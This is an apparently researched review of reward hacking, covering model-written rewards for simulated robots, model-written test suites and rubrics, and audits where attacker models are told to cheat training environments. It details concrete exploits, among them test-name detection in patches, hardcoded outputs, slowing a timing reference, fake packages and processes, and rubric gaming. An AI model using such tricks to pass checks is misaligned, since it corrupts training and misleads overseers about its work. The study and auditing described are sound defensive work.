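Ma and colleagues used the simulated humanoid, whose F measures only forward progress, to test whether F matches what people want. They ran a version of Eureka in which GPT-4 wrote one reward function per iteration and a person described in everyday language what was wrong with the resulting gait. They then showed 20 students who were not involved in the research two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained this way and one of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best reward.

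A "large majority" of the students preferred the humanoid trained with human comments, although it ran a bit slower and was the worse policy by F. This shows that a search can succeed by its own measure and still produce a gait that most viewers like less. The test covers only one task and one pair of videos, so it can't show how often F and human preferences disagree.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes closer to measuring how often policies exploit reward code written by models. Its benchmark, BIRD, puts 14 published reward-search methods into one framework, and the researchers compared six of them on four sets of simulated tasks. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained policies and rated whether each policy completed its task and whether it moved as they expected.

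Of 67 policies trained on HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The walking and crawling policies flailed frantically. To check whether reinforcement learning was just finding odd solutions, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the trained policies. The flaw is therefore in the reference reward, which people wrote and which some of the search methods use as F.

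The nine-out-of-nine result doesn't measure how often policies hack model-written reward code. Nine policies is a small sample, and the only two people who rated the videos were both involved in the research. "Unnatural" is also a broader category than reward hacking. It can cover a humanoid that flails but still moves forwards, as well as one that earns a walking reward by rocking in place without doing the task.

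In a more worrying case, a simulated care robot whose task was to scratch a patient's itch did well on the reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy scored poorly on the benchmark's separate reward for human preferences. A designer who had used only the reference reward as F would have kept the policy.

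### Searches that do without a given fitness function

Some systems don't need a person to write F. They replace it with another judge, and the policies can then exploit that judge's weaknesses.

LEARN-Opt has the language model itself write F. The model reads a plain-language description of the robot and the task, proposes a way to measure success, and turns it into code that scores the recorded movements and ranks the candidates. LEARN-Opt repeats this three times, and the three resulting analysers vote on the best candidate.

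Cardenoso and Caarls compared the votes with selections based on hand-written metrics across 150 sets of candidates. Agreement improved with more analysers, though hardly at all beyond three, and fell when each analyser had to combine more metrics. LEARN-Opt's best rewards were about as good as Eureka's or better. But giving LEARN-Opt hand-written metrics raised the ant's average speed on the search seed from 6.27 to 8.12 and cut the quadcopter's average distance from its target from 0.64 to 0.35.

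Voting reduces the mistakes that analysers make independently. If each analyser independently picked the better of two candidates 70% of the time, a majority vote of three would be right 78% of the time. But the analysers all work from the same description, so they are likely to share some misunderstandings, which voting can't remove. They also score only what the simulator records. If the log contains the positions of the kettle and bucket but not of the water, no analyser can check the pouring.

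RDA gives a vision-language model still frames taken at even intervals from a rollout. The model rates how much of the task the policy completed and looks for what went wrong. This could catch an awkward gait that a distance measure ignores. However, frames don't show how hard a robot is pressing, and a brief mistake can fall between two of them. A hand between the camera and an object might also look as if it were holding the object.

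The BIRD ratings suggest that videos can leave out much of what people need to judge a policy. People's judgements of whether a policy had completed its task correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like press buttons, but at only 0.36 on the care tasks and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. The researchers suspect that vision-language models will struggle wherever people do, and recommend giving the model numbers such as speed as well as images. Some of the disagreement on HumanoidBench presumably comes from the faulty reference reward rather than the raters.

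Dropping F doesn't have to make the search much worse. BIRD presents two methods that differ only in how they rank candidates: one uses the benchmark score, and the other uses a vision-language model that also receives numerical states. They ranked first and second overall across 21 tasks, ahead of all the published methods in the comparison. However, that ranking is based on benchmark scores, so it doesn't measure which of the two produced behaviour that people would prefer.

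Other systems use judgments of which of two policies is better. REvolve collects these judgments from people, while a system for the racing game *Gran Turismo* gets them from a vision-language model and then asks people for feedback on the chosen policy. Comparing policies is easier than giving absolute scores, but if both policies cheat, the judge can only choose the one that looks better. People also disagree about style. The two BIRD raters' scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

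### How often it happens

No published study appears to measure how often policies game reward functions written by language models. Research on reward search usually reports the final policies' scores on F. Those scores don't include policies that exploited discarded reward functions, and a policy that exploited F counts as a success.

Wang, Tang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, write shaping functions for grid worlds and found two common ways the rewards failed. In one, which they call reward flooding, the bonuses for intermediate progress can add up to a high reward even if the policy never finishes the task. In the other, the code is based on a misunderstanding of the environment, such as what a variable means.

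A bad shaping function can be worse than none. In a task where the agent has to get past lava, policies trained with the model's first shaping function succeeded 38.2% of the time, compared with 64.4% for policies trained without shaping. Revising the function after short test runs raised the success rate to 54.4%, still below the rate without shaping. But in the harder key-and-door task, revised shaping raised success from 2.3% to 97.6%.

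Their system flags a possible exploit when the average shaped reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, as would happen with the hovering arm. Wang, Tang and colleagues warn that the flag is "not proof of reward hacking". It also depends on a reliable measure of success, so it would miss a policy that exploited a flaw in F.

For comparison, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) covers standard and custom environments whose rewards did not come from language models. Its data were 15,247 rollouts from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these and found hacking in 21.3%, with 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in simulated robot tasks.

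The 21.3% figure is a poor baseline, partly because the researchers built three of the 15 environments specifically to provoke hacking. They also list energy efficiency as the true objective for the robot tasks, so a policy that runs fast and wastes energy, as the usual reward encourages, might be counted as hacking. Their own detectors labelled the other 13,091 rollouts, which they acknowledge is circular.

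Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Fifteen environments, five algorithms and ten random seeds make 750 training runs, or about 20 rollouts per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues say that hacking emerges between rollouts 200 and 800, which would be possible only if they recorded a small sample of each run's rollouts. Two of the five algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, choose from a fixed list of actions, so in their standard form they can't control robots that need continuous motor commands.

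In the grid-world study by Booth and colleagues, 53% of the human participants submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. This figure measures how often people wrote faulty reward functions, and a policy might never exploit some of the faults. The grid world is small enough to compute the best policy for any reward function, so researchers could run the same test on functions written by language models and compare the two rates.

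*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, recommends against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one number. It recommends that researchers state what they are counting, how many independent runs they did, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. To give a useful rate for robot tasks, a reward search would need to count policies that exploit the model's code separately from policies that exploit F. Eureka already trains a policy on each working candidate and records both its reward and its F score, so every search produces much of the data for the first count. The second count requires people to watch the policies that scored well.

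## Tests and rubrics that models write as rewards

A reward search for a robot has to produce one good function, but training a language model requires verifiers for thousands of tasks. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on the Chinese company's open language models, describes training steps that each used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts per task, or about 25,000 rollouts. About two-thirds of the tasks involved coding.

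Writing that many verifiers by hand would be slow, so models write many of them. Xiaomi collected development requests from its own employees and had agents write the tests. For office work, agents wrote both the tasks and the rubrics. These setups often have no separate fitness function F. The test suite or rubric is both the reward and the measure of success, so a flaw in it goes unnoticed unless somebody compares it with a stricter check.

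### How a model writes a test suite

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is a pipeline for competition programming, where a program must read an input and print the right output within a time limit. GPT-4o writes all the parts, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

The pipeline starts by proposing inputs. GPT-4o writes ten small ones directly, imitating the examples in the problem statement. Language models are bad at writing out large valid inputs, so GPT-4o writes small programs to generate those. One program draws random inputs within the problem's limits, and the pipeline runs it 20 times. If the answers fall into categories such as yes and no, GPT-4o instead writes one generator per category, because random inputs might nearly all have the answer "no". Finally, GPT-4o describes flawed programs that somebody might submit, works out the situations where they would fail, and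 writes a generator for each situation.

He and colleagues give an example of why these last inputs matter. The task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root, and a naive program walks up from each node separately. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, a typical node is a dozen or so steps from the root, so the program takes about a million steps. On a single chain of the same size, it takes about five billion. The program would pass every random test but run out of time on the chain.

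Next, the pipeline removes invalid inputs with a checking function that GPT-4o also writes. It then computes the expected outputs by running up to eight human-written solutions on every input. If two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs, the pipeline accepts their shared outputs as correct. About a quarter of the problems can have several correct outputs, such as a set printed in any order, so GPT-4o writes a special comparison function for them.

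GPT-4o therefore never has to work out the right answer. But the method requires an existing solution to each problem, and only 68% of the problems that He and colleagues collected came with one. The finished dataset has 26,600 problems.

### Accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work

A test suite can accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. He et al. measure the first error with precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and the second with recall, the share of correct programs that the suite accepts.

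Suppose a policy writes 100 programs for the tree problem, 20 of them correct. A suite without the chain might accept all 20 and also 12 slow ones. Its recall is 100%, but its precision is 20/32, or 62.5%. Now suppose the answer is a set and the suite compares outputs as plain text. It might reject all 80 wrong programs along with eight correct ones that print the set in a different order. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 12/20, or 60%.

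How a test suite's errors affect training depends on the algorithm. GRPO, a common choice for language models, has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. If the suite judges all eight correctly, the average is 0.25, so GRPO reinforces each correct attempt with a weight of +0.75 and discourages each wrong one with −0.25. If the suite also accepts one wrong program, the average rises to 0.375 and that program gets the same +0.625 as the correct ones. If the suite rejects one of the correct programs, that program gets −0.125, the same as the wrong ones. If it rejects both, every attempt gets 0 and the policy learns nothing from the task.

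He and colleagues compared their tests with two earlier datasets, TACO and CodeContests, using the verdicts of the contest websites or the official tests as the truth:

| Who wrote the programs | TACO: precision / recall | CodeContests: precision / recall | HardTestGen: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model | 61.0% / 79.0% | 51.6% / 86.0% | 79.2% / 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% / 75.4% | 84.7% / 89.0% | 93.2% / 96.5% |
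| Human contestants | 81.5% / 80.8% | 77.9% / 86.3% | 79.1% / 93.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the generator programs. Precision on the small model's programs was 42.4% with only the ten inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly.

On the hardest problems, precision for the small model was still only 55.9%, so almost half of the programs the suite accepted were wrong. Part of the reason is that fewer programs are correct on hard problems. A suite that accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones has a precision of 95% if half the programs are correct, but only 29% if one in fifty is. The tasks a policy can barely solve, where it has the most to learn, therefore tend to have the least reliable rewards.

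### Test suites for real software projects

Competition problems come with accepted solutions, but a bug report from a software project may include little beyond a description, so a model that writes tests for it has to work out the right behaviour from the text.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents write tests for 619 bug fixes and feature requests in ten programming languages. Each task had a gold patch, which is the reference fix, and a pool of other patches that coding agents had written. The official tests sorted the pooled patches into 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect ones across all tasks, or about 45 and 89 per task. An agent wrote a test suite for each issue, and Lu and colleagues ran it on the buggy code, the gold patch and every patch in the pool.

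Their strictest measure counts a suite only if it fails on the buggy code, passes on the gold patch, accepts every correct patch and rejects every incorrect one. They tested 12 combinations of a model and the agent software around it. The best was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, which met the standard on 57 of the 619 tasks, or 9.21%. The table shows four of the stronger models:

| Model | Fails on buggy code, passes on gold patch | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Every verdict right |
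|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

The 9.21% figure understates the quality of the suites. A suite with an independent 98% chance of judging each of 133 patches correctly would judge all of them correctly only about 7% of the time. Lu and colleagues also removed the tasks for which a panel of models consistently wrote tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, so the remaining tasks are hard.

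The rates for single patches are more relevant to training. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and 100 are correct. At GPT-5.6-sol's average rates, the suites would reward about 50 of the correct attempts and up to about 103 of the 900 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards could go to wrong work. A real training run would have different rates, because Lu and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the pool to keep it diverse.

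Some of these errors are really disagreements with the official tests. In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when its configuration listed several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6-sol's test ignored it. The model's test also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests don't require. The issue doesn't cover either behavior, so it's hard to count these differences as mistakes by the model.

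Lu and colleagues also showed that models can learn to write better tests. They fine-tuned a Qwen3 model on examples of test writing, selected by how well the resulting tests separated correct from incorrect patches. The model also got better at fixing bugs. The share of tasks where its tests classified every patch correctly rose from 1.29% to 3.88%, which is still far too low for a dependable verifier.

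Models do no better when they have a specific wrong patch to block. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) reports that 61.9% of the tests a model wrote to block known exploits failed on the gold patch.

Rajan also looked for wrong fixes in data already used for training. The open coding agent SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from about 5,000 attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan took 873 of the patches that differed from the gold patch and ran them on extra inputs. A model then reviewed the differences in behaviour on cases that the issue described, and judged 6.9% of the patches to be wrong. The estimate is 6.4% if two reviewing models have to agree and 10.5% if either one is enough, but no person checked the labels.

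Before training, Xiaomi looks for tests that are too weak or too strict. A coding agent attempts each task four times, and an auditing agent judges from the specification whether each attempt is correct. If the auditor judges a passing attempt wrong, the tests may be too weak, and if it judges a failing attempt correct, they may be too strict. People or agents can then review those tasks. The auditor is also a model, so its judgements may be wrong.

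### How a rubric becomes a reward

Tests can't settle whether a medical answer or a web page is good. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model uses a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 items for each question, and labels each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, another model marks which items an answer meets. The reward is commonly the weighted share of items met, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes. If three items have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last earns 0.7.

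Xiaomi combines rubrics with tests for some of its coding tasks. An agent studies several earlier attempts at a task and writes one set of criteria for the finished code, such as handling of edge cases, and another for how the policy worked, such as whether it checked the effects of its changes. A grading agent then scores each new attempt on both sets, and the reward is

R = R_test × S_sol × S_beh

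where R_test is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, S_sol is the solution score and S_beh is the behaviour score. The table shows some constructed examples with both scores between 0 and 1, next to a reward that averages the three numbers:

| Attempt | Test | Solution | Behaviour | Xiaomi's product | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails, but impresses the grader | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.60 |
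| Passes, poor ratings | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Passes, fair ratings | 1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Passes, high ratings | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

If the reward were an average of the test result and the grader's score, a policy could earn more from broken code that the grader scores highly than from working code that it scores poorly. Multiplying the two prevents this because a failed test always makes the reward 0.

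If a policy's code already passes, raising the grader's ratings from fair to high nearly doubles its reward, from 0.42 to 0.81, whether or not the code has improved. Xiaomi uses this formula on tasks with high pass rates. If all 16 attempts pass, the tests give them all the same reward, so GRPO's whole learning signal comes from the grader's scores. A policy might learn to raise its ratings without improving its code, for example by running checks and ignoring the results. Xiaomi's grader can inspect the code and the execution results, which should make it harder to fool than one that only reads the policy's account of its work.

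Both kinds of test error also affect the product. If the tests reject a correct program, no rating can raise its reward, and if they accept an exploit, only a low rating from the grader can reduce its reward.

For the remaining coding tasks, Xiaomi's grader compares all attempts at a task and shifts credit from worse passing attempts to better ones. For example, if two of four attempts pass, each has a weight of +0.5 under GRPO. If the grader halves the credit of the worse one, Xiaomi rescales the two weights to about +0.67 and +0.33 so that they still total 1, then makes some final adjustments. The grader can also treat a confirmed hack as a failure.

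### Rubrics that reward the wrong answer

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a question pushes for a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. One task supplies documents about the drug ivermectin and demands the probability, as a single percentage, that it prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no prevention trials, so an honest answer has to explain that nobody can derive the number.

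Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials existed. It also gave points for stating a number and for not hedging. An attacking model read the rubric, answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

Qin and colleagues ran this test on 150 tasks with rubrics from eleven models. A rubric counted as exploited if the attacker's answer scored at least as high as the honest answer and a checking model found that the attacker's answer violated a written list of claims that the evidence allows and forbids. The share of rubrics exploited ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

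These rates depend heavily on the checker. For one model's 45 rubrics, Qin and colleagues changed only the checker's configuration, keeping the rubrics, answers and scores fixed, and got exploitation rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%. In the main comparison, Opus 5 was both the attacker and the checker. The attacker also reads the rubric and tries to beat it, so the rates measure what a policy could exploit, not what a trained policy would find.

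*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used rubrics to train policies to answer medical and science questions, and a panel of stronger models from other families graded the same answers. When weak graders supplied the training reward, it rose without a matching improvement in the panel's grades. Stronger training graders greatly reduced this exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

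Even with a strong grader, the policies' answers became more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and models that judged them without a rubric rated their overall quality lower. Rubrics mostly list things an answer should contain, so a policy can meet more items by writing more, and a false sentence doesn't lower the score unless an item penalises it. The grader can therefore apply every item correctly and still reward a worse answer.

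*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists flattery and self-praise among the ways policies exploit graders. To discourage such tricks, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that a fixed template no longer earns a reliable reward.

### Lenient verifiers against an exact oracle

In the rubric studies, the stricter judge is another model, which may share some of the grader's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a task whose true score a program can calculate. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. The true score combines precision and recall, so naming exactly the right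 features earns 1.

They trained a model with four billion parameters for 150 steps on several faulty verifiers and recorded the true score alongside. The policy started at 0.731:

| Verifier during training | True score afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 in two runs | The explanations improved |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 | The policy named extra features |
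| Checks only that no relevant feature is missing | 0.692 | The policy named extra features |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | The reward reached its maximum and 137 of 150 steps taught nothing |
| Makes random errors on 15% of features | 0.678 and 0.648 | The errors drowned out much of the signal |
| Language model (Claude Haiku) reads out the named features | 0.865 | No measurable harm |

At the end of the run in which the true score fell to 0.667, below its level before training, the second verifier in the table gave a score of 0.940 on held-out cases. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the training had succeeded. One late explanation named eight features when only three mattered. The lenient verifier gave it full marks, while the exact formula gives a precision of 3/8, a recall of 1 and a score of about 0.55.

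The size of the damage is much less certain than its direction. In the original setup, training on the lenient verifier did 0.218 worse than training on the exact one. In ten further comparisons with different models, settings and software, it always did worse, but only by 0.017 to 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap, and none accounted for it. The result for the language-model judge also comes from a single run.

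Lenient verifiers did more harm than overly strict ones for the same amount of misranking, apparently because the policy could learn to exploit them. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics problems in which rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. The errors in that experiment were random, though, so the policy couldn't learn to trigger them the way it can learn to name eight features every time.

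### Whether weak tests harm training

He and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 5,000 programming problems, one with TACO's tests and the other with their own HardTestGen tests. On 105 new problems, 38.5% of single attempts succeeded before training, 37.0% after training with TACO's tests and 39.4% after training with HardTestGen's. With ten attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 59 problems at least once, the TACO version 60 and the HardTestGen version 68. Better tests seem to have helped, but the paper reports only one trained model for each set of tests. HardTestGen's tests also make fewer of both kinds of error, so the comparison can't show which reduction mattered.

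*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) isolates the effect of accepting wrong solutions, using weaknesses that already exist in the tests of MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The experiment was preregistered, meaning its analysis plan was public before the results came in. Rajan reports a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

An average over all problems can hide a larger effect on the few with weak tests. The gap was 1.60 points on the 47 problems that count as weakly tested under the broadest definition. Other definitions give gaps of about 1 to 3.5 points, but the largest comes from just ten problems, and the gap is no longer statistically clear when the definition covers only the weaker suites.

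The small MBPP effect and the larger one in the access-rule experiment may both be right. In the access-rule task, naming more features raised the reward on almost every case. A weak test for a short Python problem may accept one particular wrong program. The policy has to find that program by chance, and it won't help with the next problem. Exploits that work across many tasks, such as ending a program before the tests run, are probably a greater danger in training than the same number of unrelated gaps in tests.

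## Attacking a training environment before training starts

Developers can look for exploits before training by instructing a language model to cheat. The model, which researchers call the attacker, gets a task from the training environment and tries to earn the reward without completing it. If it succeeds, the developers can fix the task or drop it.

The developers first decide what the attacker may read. They then run its submissions through the real verifier and check whether each one that passes is an exploit or a correct solution. The measured share of hackable tasks depends on each step, so two audits of the same tasks can report rates that differ by a factor of two or more.

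### What the attacker can read

A blind attacker gets only the task and the workspace, as the policy would. A verifier-aware attacker can also read the verifier's source code.

The difference is large. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, compared the two on 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent works at a command line on jobs such as configuring a server. Three models attacked each task three times under each condition. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that earned the reward without solving the task:

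| Attacker | Blind | Verifier-aware |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 99.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the weakest attacker without the source code, but when given the code it did better than Opus 5 did without it. These rates don't measure how common weak verifiers are, because Zeng and colleagues selected tasks that a smaller model could both solve and hack.

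*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what an attacker can do with the source. In KernelBench, a policy writes a fast program for a graphics processor, and its reward is a reference program's running time divided by the submitted program's running time. The policy can therefore raise its reward by slowing down the reference. One verifier-aware attacker located the reference program in memory and made it do pointless calculations before each timed run, and the verifier reported a 93,862-fold speedup. None of 49 blind attempts on the same task found this exploit.

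A policy in training makes far more attempts than an attacker does, and training reinforces any exploit the policy finds by accident. Giving the attacker access to the source, which the policy won't have, partly makes up for its smaller number of attempts. However, the attacker may find some exploits that no policy ever would.

Rajan gave attackers even more help on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. The attacker received the bug report, the failing tests that a fix has to make pass, and the first 30 lines of the gold patch. The prompt labelled those lines as the real fix and required the exploit to be something else.

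An attacker can also target a whole benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an auditing agent that works from a list of flaw types found in past cases of reward hacking. It analyses the benchmark and builds a working hack that gets the highest possible score without solving any problems. According to Rajan, BenchJack found 219 flaws of eight types in ten agent benchmarks. This count doesn't give the share of tasks that can be hacked, because one flaw in the software that runs a benchmark might affect every task in it, while another might affect only one.

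### What the attackers submit

On SWE-bench Verified, Rajan's attacker proposed up to three patches per task and rated its confidence in each. Only patches rated 7 out of 10 or higher went to the test suite. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 127 such patches. One checks its call stack and skips the old behaviour only when it finds the names of two test functions. Another always returns the string "memoryview", which the test expects, regardless of the data it receives.

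Attackers on terminal tasks work in a live workspace, so they can also change the machine. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 successful hacks by Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, and sorted them into overlapping categories. About 62% were hollow implementations, which pass the tests but contain no real logic. The attacker made up the expected output in 29% of the hacks, read the verifier's source or an answer key in 15%, and replaced system programs or libraries in 12%.

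One task often has several independent exploits. Zhong and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. One attacker installed empty packages with the right names. Another started a dummy process that looked like the display server, and a third replaced the program that lists the resolutions with a script that prints the three expected lines. Checking that the packages were real would not have caught the other two exploits.

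### Checking whether a pass is an exploit

A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task properly. In the terminal audit, 4,848 attack runs passed the verifier, and a judging model classified a quarter of them as legitimate solutions. Bercovich and colleagues report that 48% of Opus 4.6's passing runs were legitimate, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without a judge, the audit would have made the tasks that Opus 4.6 attacked look much weaker than they are.

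The judge receives the record of the run, the reward and the verifier's output, and has to decide whether the run was a real solution, a rewarded shortcut or a clear exploit, such as copying leaked answers. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed at least one hack, and found no false positives. If those 49 were a random sample, the true share of false positives could still be as high as about 6%. The check also doesn't cover hacks that the judge mistook for honest work.

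Rajan confirms exploits by running the code. A script first compares each passing patch with the gold patch line by line, ignoring comments and spacing, and discards any that match. For the rest, Claude Opus 5.5 writes a small program that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks which of them the bug report describes. The program runs twice on the gold patch, to drop inputs whose results vary at random, and then once on each remaining patch. A task counts as hackable if at least one passing patch gives a different result from the gold patch on any remaining input.

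The same 127 patches from Sonnet 4 produce four different rates, depending on what has to happen before a task counts:

| A task counts if at least one patch | Tasks out of 49 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| passes the tests | 14 | 28.6% |
| also behaves differently from the gold patch | 11 | 22.4% |
| also looks like a hack to a person who read it | 8 | 16.3% |
| also behaves differently on a case in the bug report | 4 | 8.2% |

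The comparison with the gold patch lowers the rate because the attacker sometimes wrote the correct fix. On three tasks, only the correct fix passed.

Manual review lowers the figure again because a patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't always wrong. In one Django task, the gold patch returns an empty result for any empty collection, but the attacker's patch does so only for an empty list. The bug report mentions only the empty list, so the reviewer called the attacker's patch borderline.

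The strictest count leaves out some obvious hacks. One patch for the astronomy library Astropy checks whether a property is named "bar", as it is in the test, and if so gives it the exact text the test expects. The task isn't among the four because the patch differs from the gold patch only on cases the bug report doesn't state. The real rate for Sonnet 4 is therefore probably closer to 16% than to 8%, although 49 tasks is too few for a precise estimate.

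Running the code can also miss cheating. If a policy copied the official fix from the project's version history, its patch would behave exactly like the gold patch and pass Rajan's check. A judge that reads the whole run could notice the copying, but without running the code it may miss a subtle error in a plausible patch.

### A stronger attacker on the same tasks

Rajan repeated the attack with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the excerpt from the gold patch and three times without it. The table shows the average share of the 49 tasks:

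| Attacker | Some patch passes | Hackable | Differs on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, with excerpt (one run) | 28.6% | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, with excerpt | 65.3% | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, without excerpt | 49.0% | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Given the same prompt and tests, the stronger attacker found more than twice as many hackable tasks, so a rate like 22.4% depends on the attacker as much as on the tests.

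Without the excerpt, the attacker passes fewer tasks, presumably because the excerpt points it to the relevant code. It also returns the correct fix much more often. Without the excerpt, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) were the gold patch, compared with 6 of 141 (4%) with it. The attacker labelled one of them "minimal true fix". According to Rajan, when a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. The model may also have memorised some of the fixes, since SWE-bench Verified has been public since 2024. Either way, an audit that counted every pass would have reported a rate of 49.0% instead of the verified 32.0%.

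The 32.0% rate is more relevant to training, because a policy doesn't get to read the gold patch. But this attacker could still read the tests, which a policy often can't. Each of Rajan's runs is a single try with at most three patches per task. With the excerpt, each run found 28 or 29 hackable tasks, but 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one of the three runs. More runs would probably find more hackable tasks.

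Rajan also used the results of 134 public submissions to SWE-bench to test whether hackable tasks are easier for ordinary coding agents. These agents passed the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. Most of that gap arises because the hackable tasks are nearly the same as the tasks whose tests a model can pass at all. Sonnet 5.5 got some patch to pass on 32 tasks and hacked 28 of them. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others that the attacker could pass, and pooled the three runs to reduce noise, a real but modest effect remained.

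The same comparison is poor evidence that an audit is correct. Before Rajan removed the three false positives from Sonnet 4's list, 123 of the 134 submissions did better on the flagged tasks, by an average of 14.1 points. But all the submissions faced the same 49 tasks, and randomly chosen tasks of similar difficulty give a gap that large 8% of the time. Removing the false positives cut the gap to 7.6 points.

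The sample comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. Claude models wrote both the attacks and the programs that checked them, so the two may share blind spots. A person read the 20 Sonnet 4 patches that weren't copies of the gold patch and agreed with the automated check on all of them, but nobody read the 179 Sonnet 5.5 patches that differed from the gold patch.

SWE-bench Verified is mainly a test of finished models. R2E-Gym is a set of coding tasks designed for training. Rajan had usable results on 16 R2E-Gym tasks, of which between two and four were hackable. The count is uncertain because the audit hadn't saved the full exploit files, and on two of the four tasks the attacker's declared strategies match the official fix.

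Sonnet 5.5 found fewer exploits in one-shot attacks on newer benchmarks. It hacked 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, and had to read the verifier for both Terminal-Bench hacks. It also hacked 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, which its maintainers had already repaired. Here a pass counted as a hack only if Rajan had an extra test that the reference solution passed and the hack failed. This rule avoids counting harmless differences but misses any hack for which nobody wrote such a test.

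### Three counts of the same terminal tasks

Three papers from overlapping groups of researchers report on an audit of five collections of terminal tasks. All three used Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as attackers, without access to the verifier, and all three report 3,632 hacks. They disagree about how many tasks are hackable:

| | Zhong and colleagues | Bercovich and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
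|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks audited | 1,968 | 1,860 | 1,860 |
| Hackable tasks | 323 (16%) | 331 (18%) | 409 (22%) |
| Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) | 13 (15%) | 14 (16%) | 47 (53%) |

The count of 1,968 audited tasks includes 108 duplicates because some of the collections overlap. Removing the duplicates leaves 1,860.

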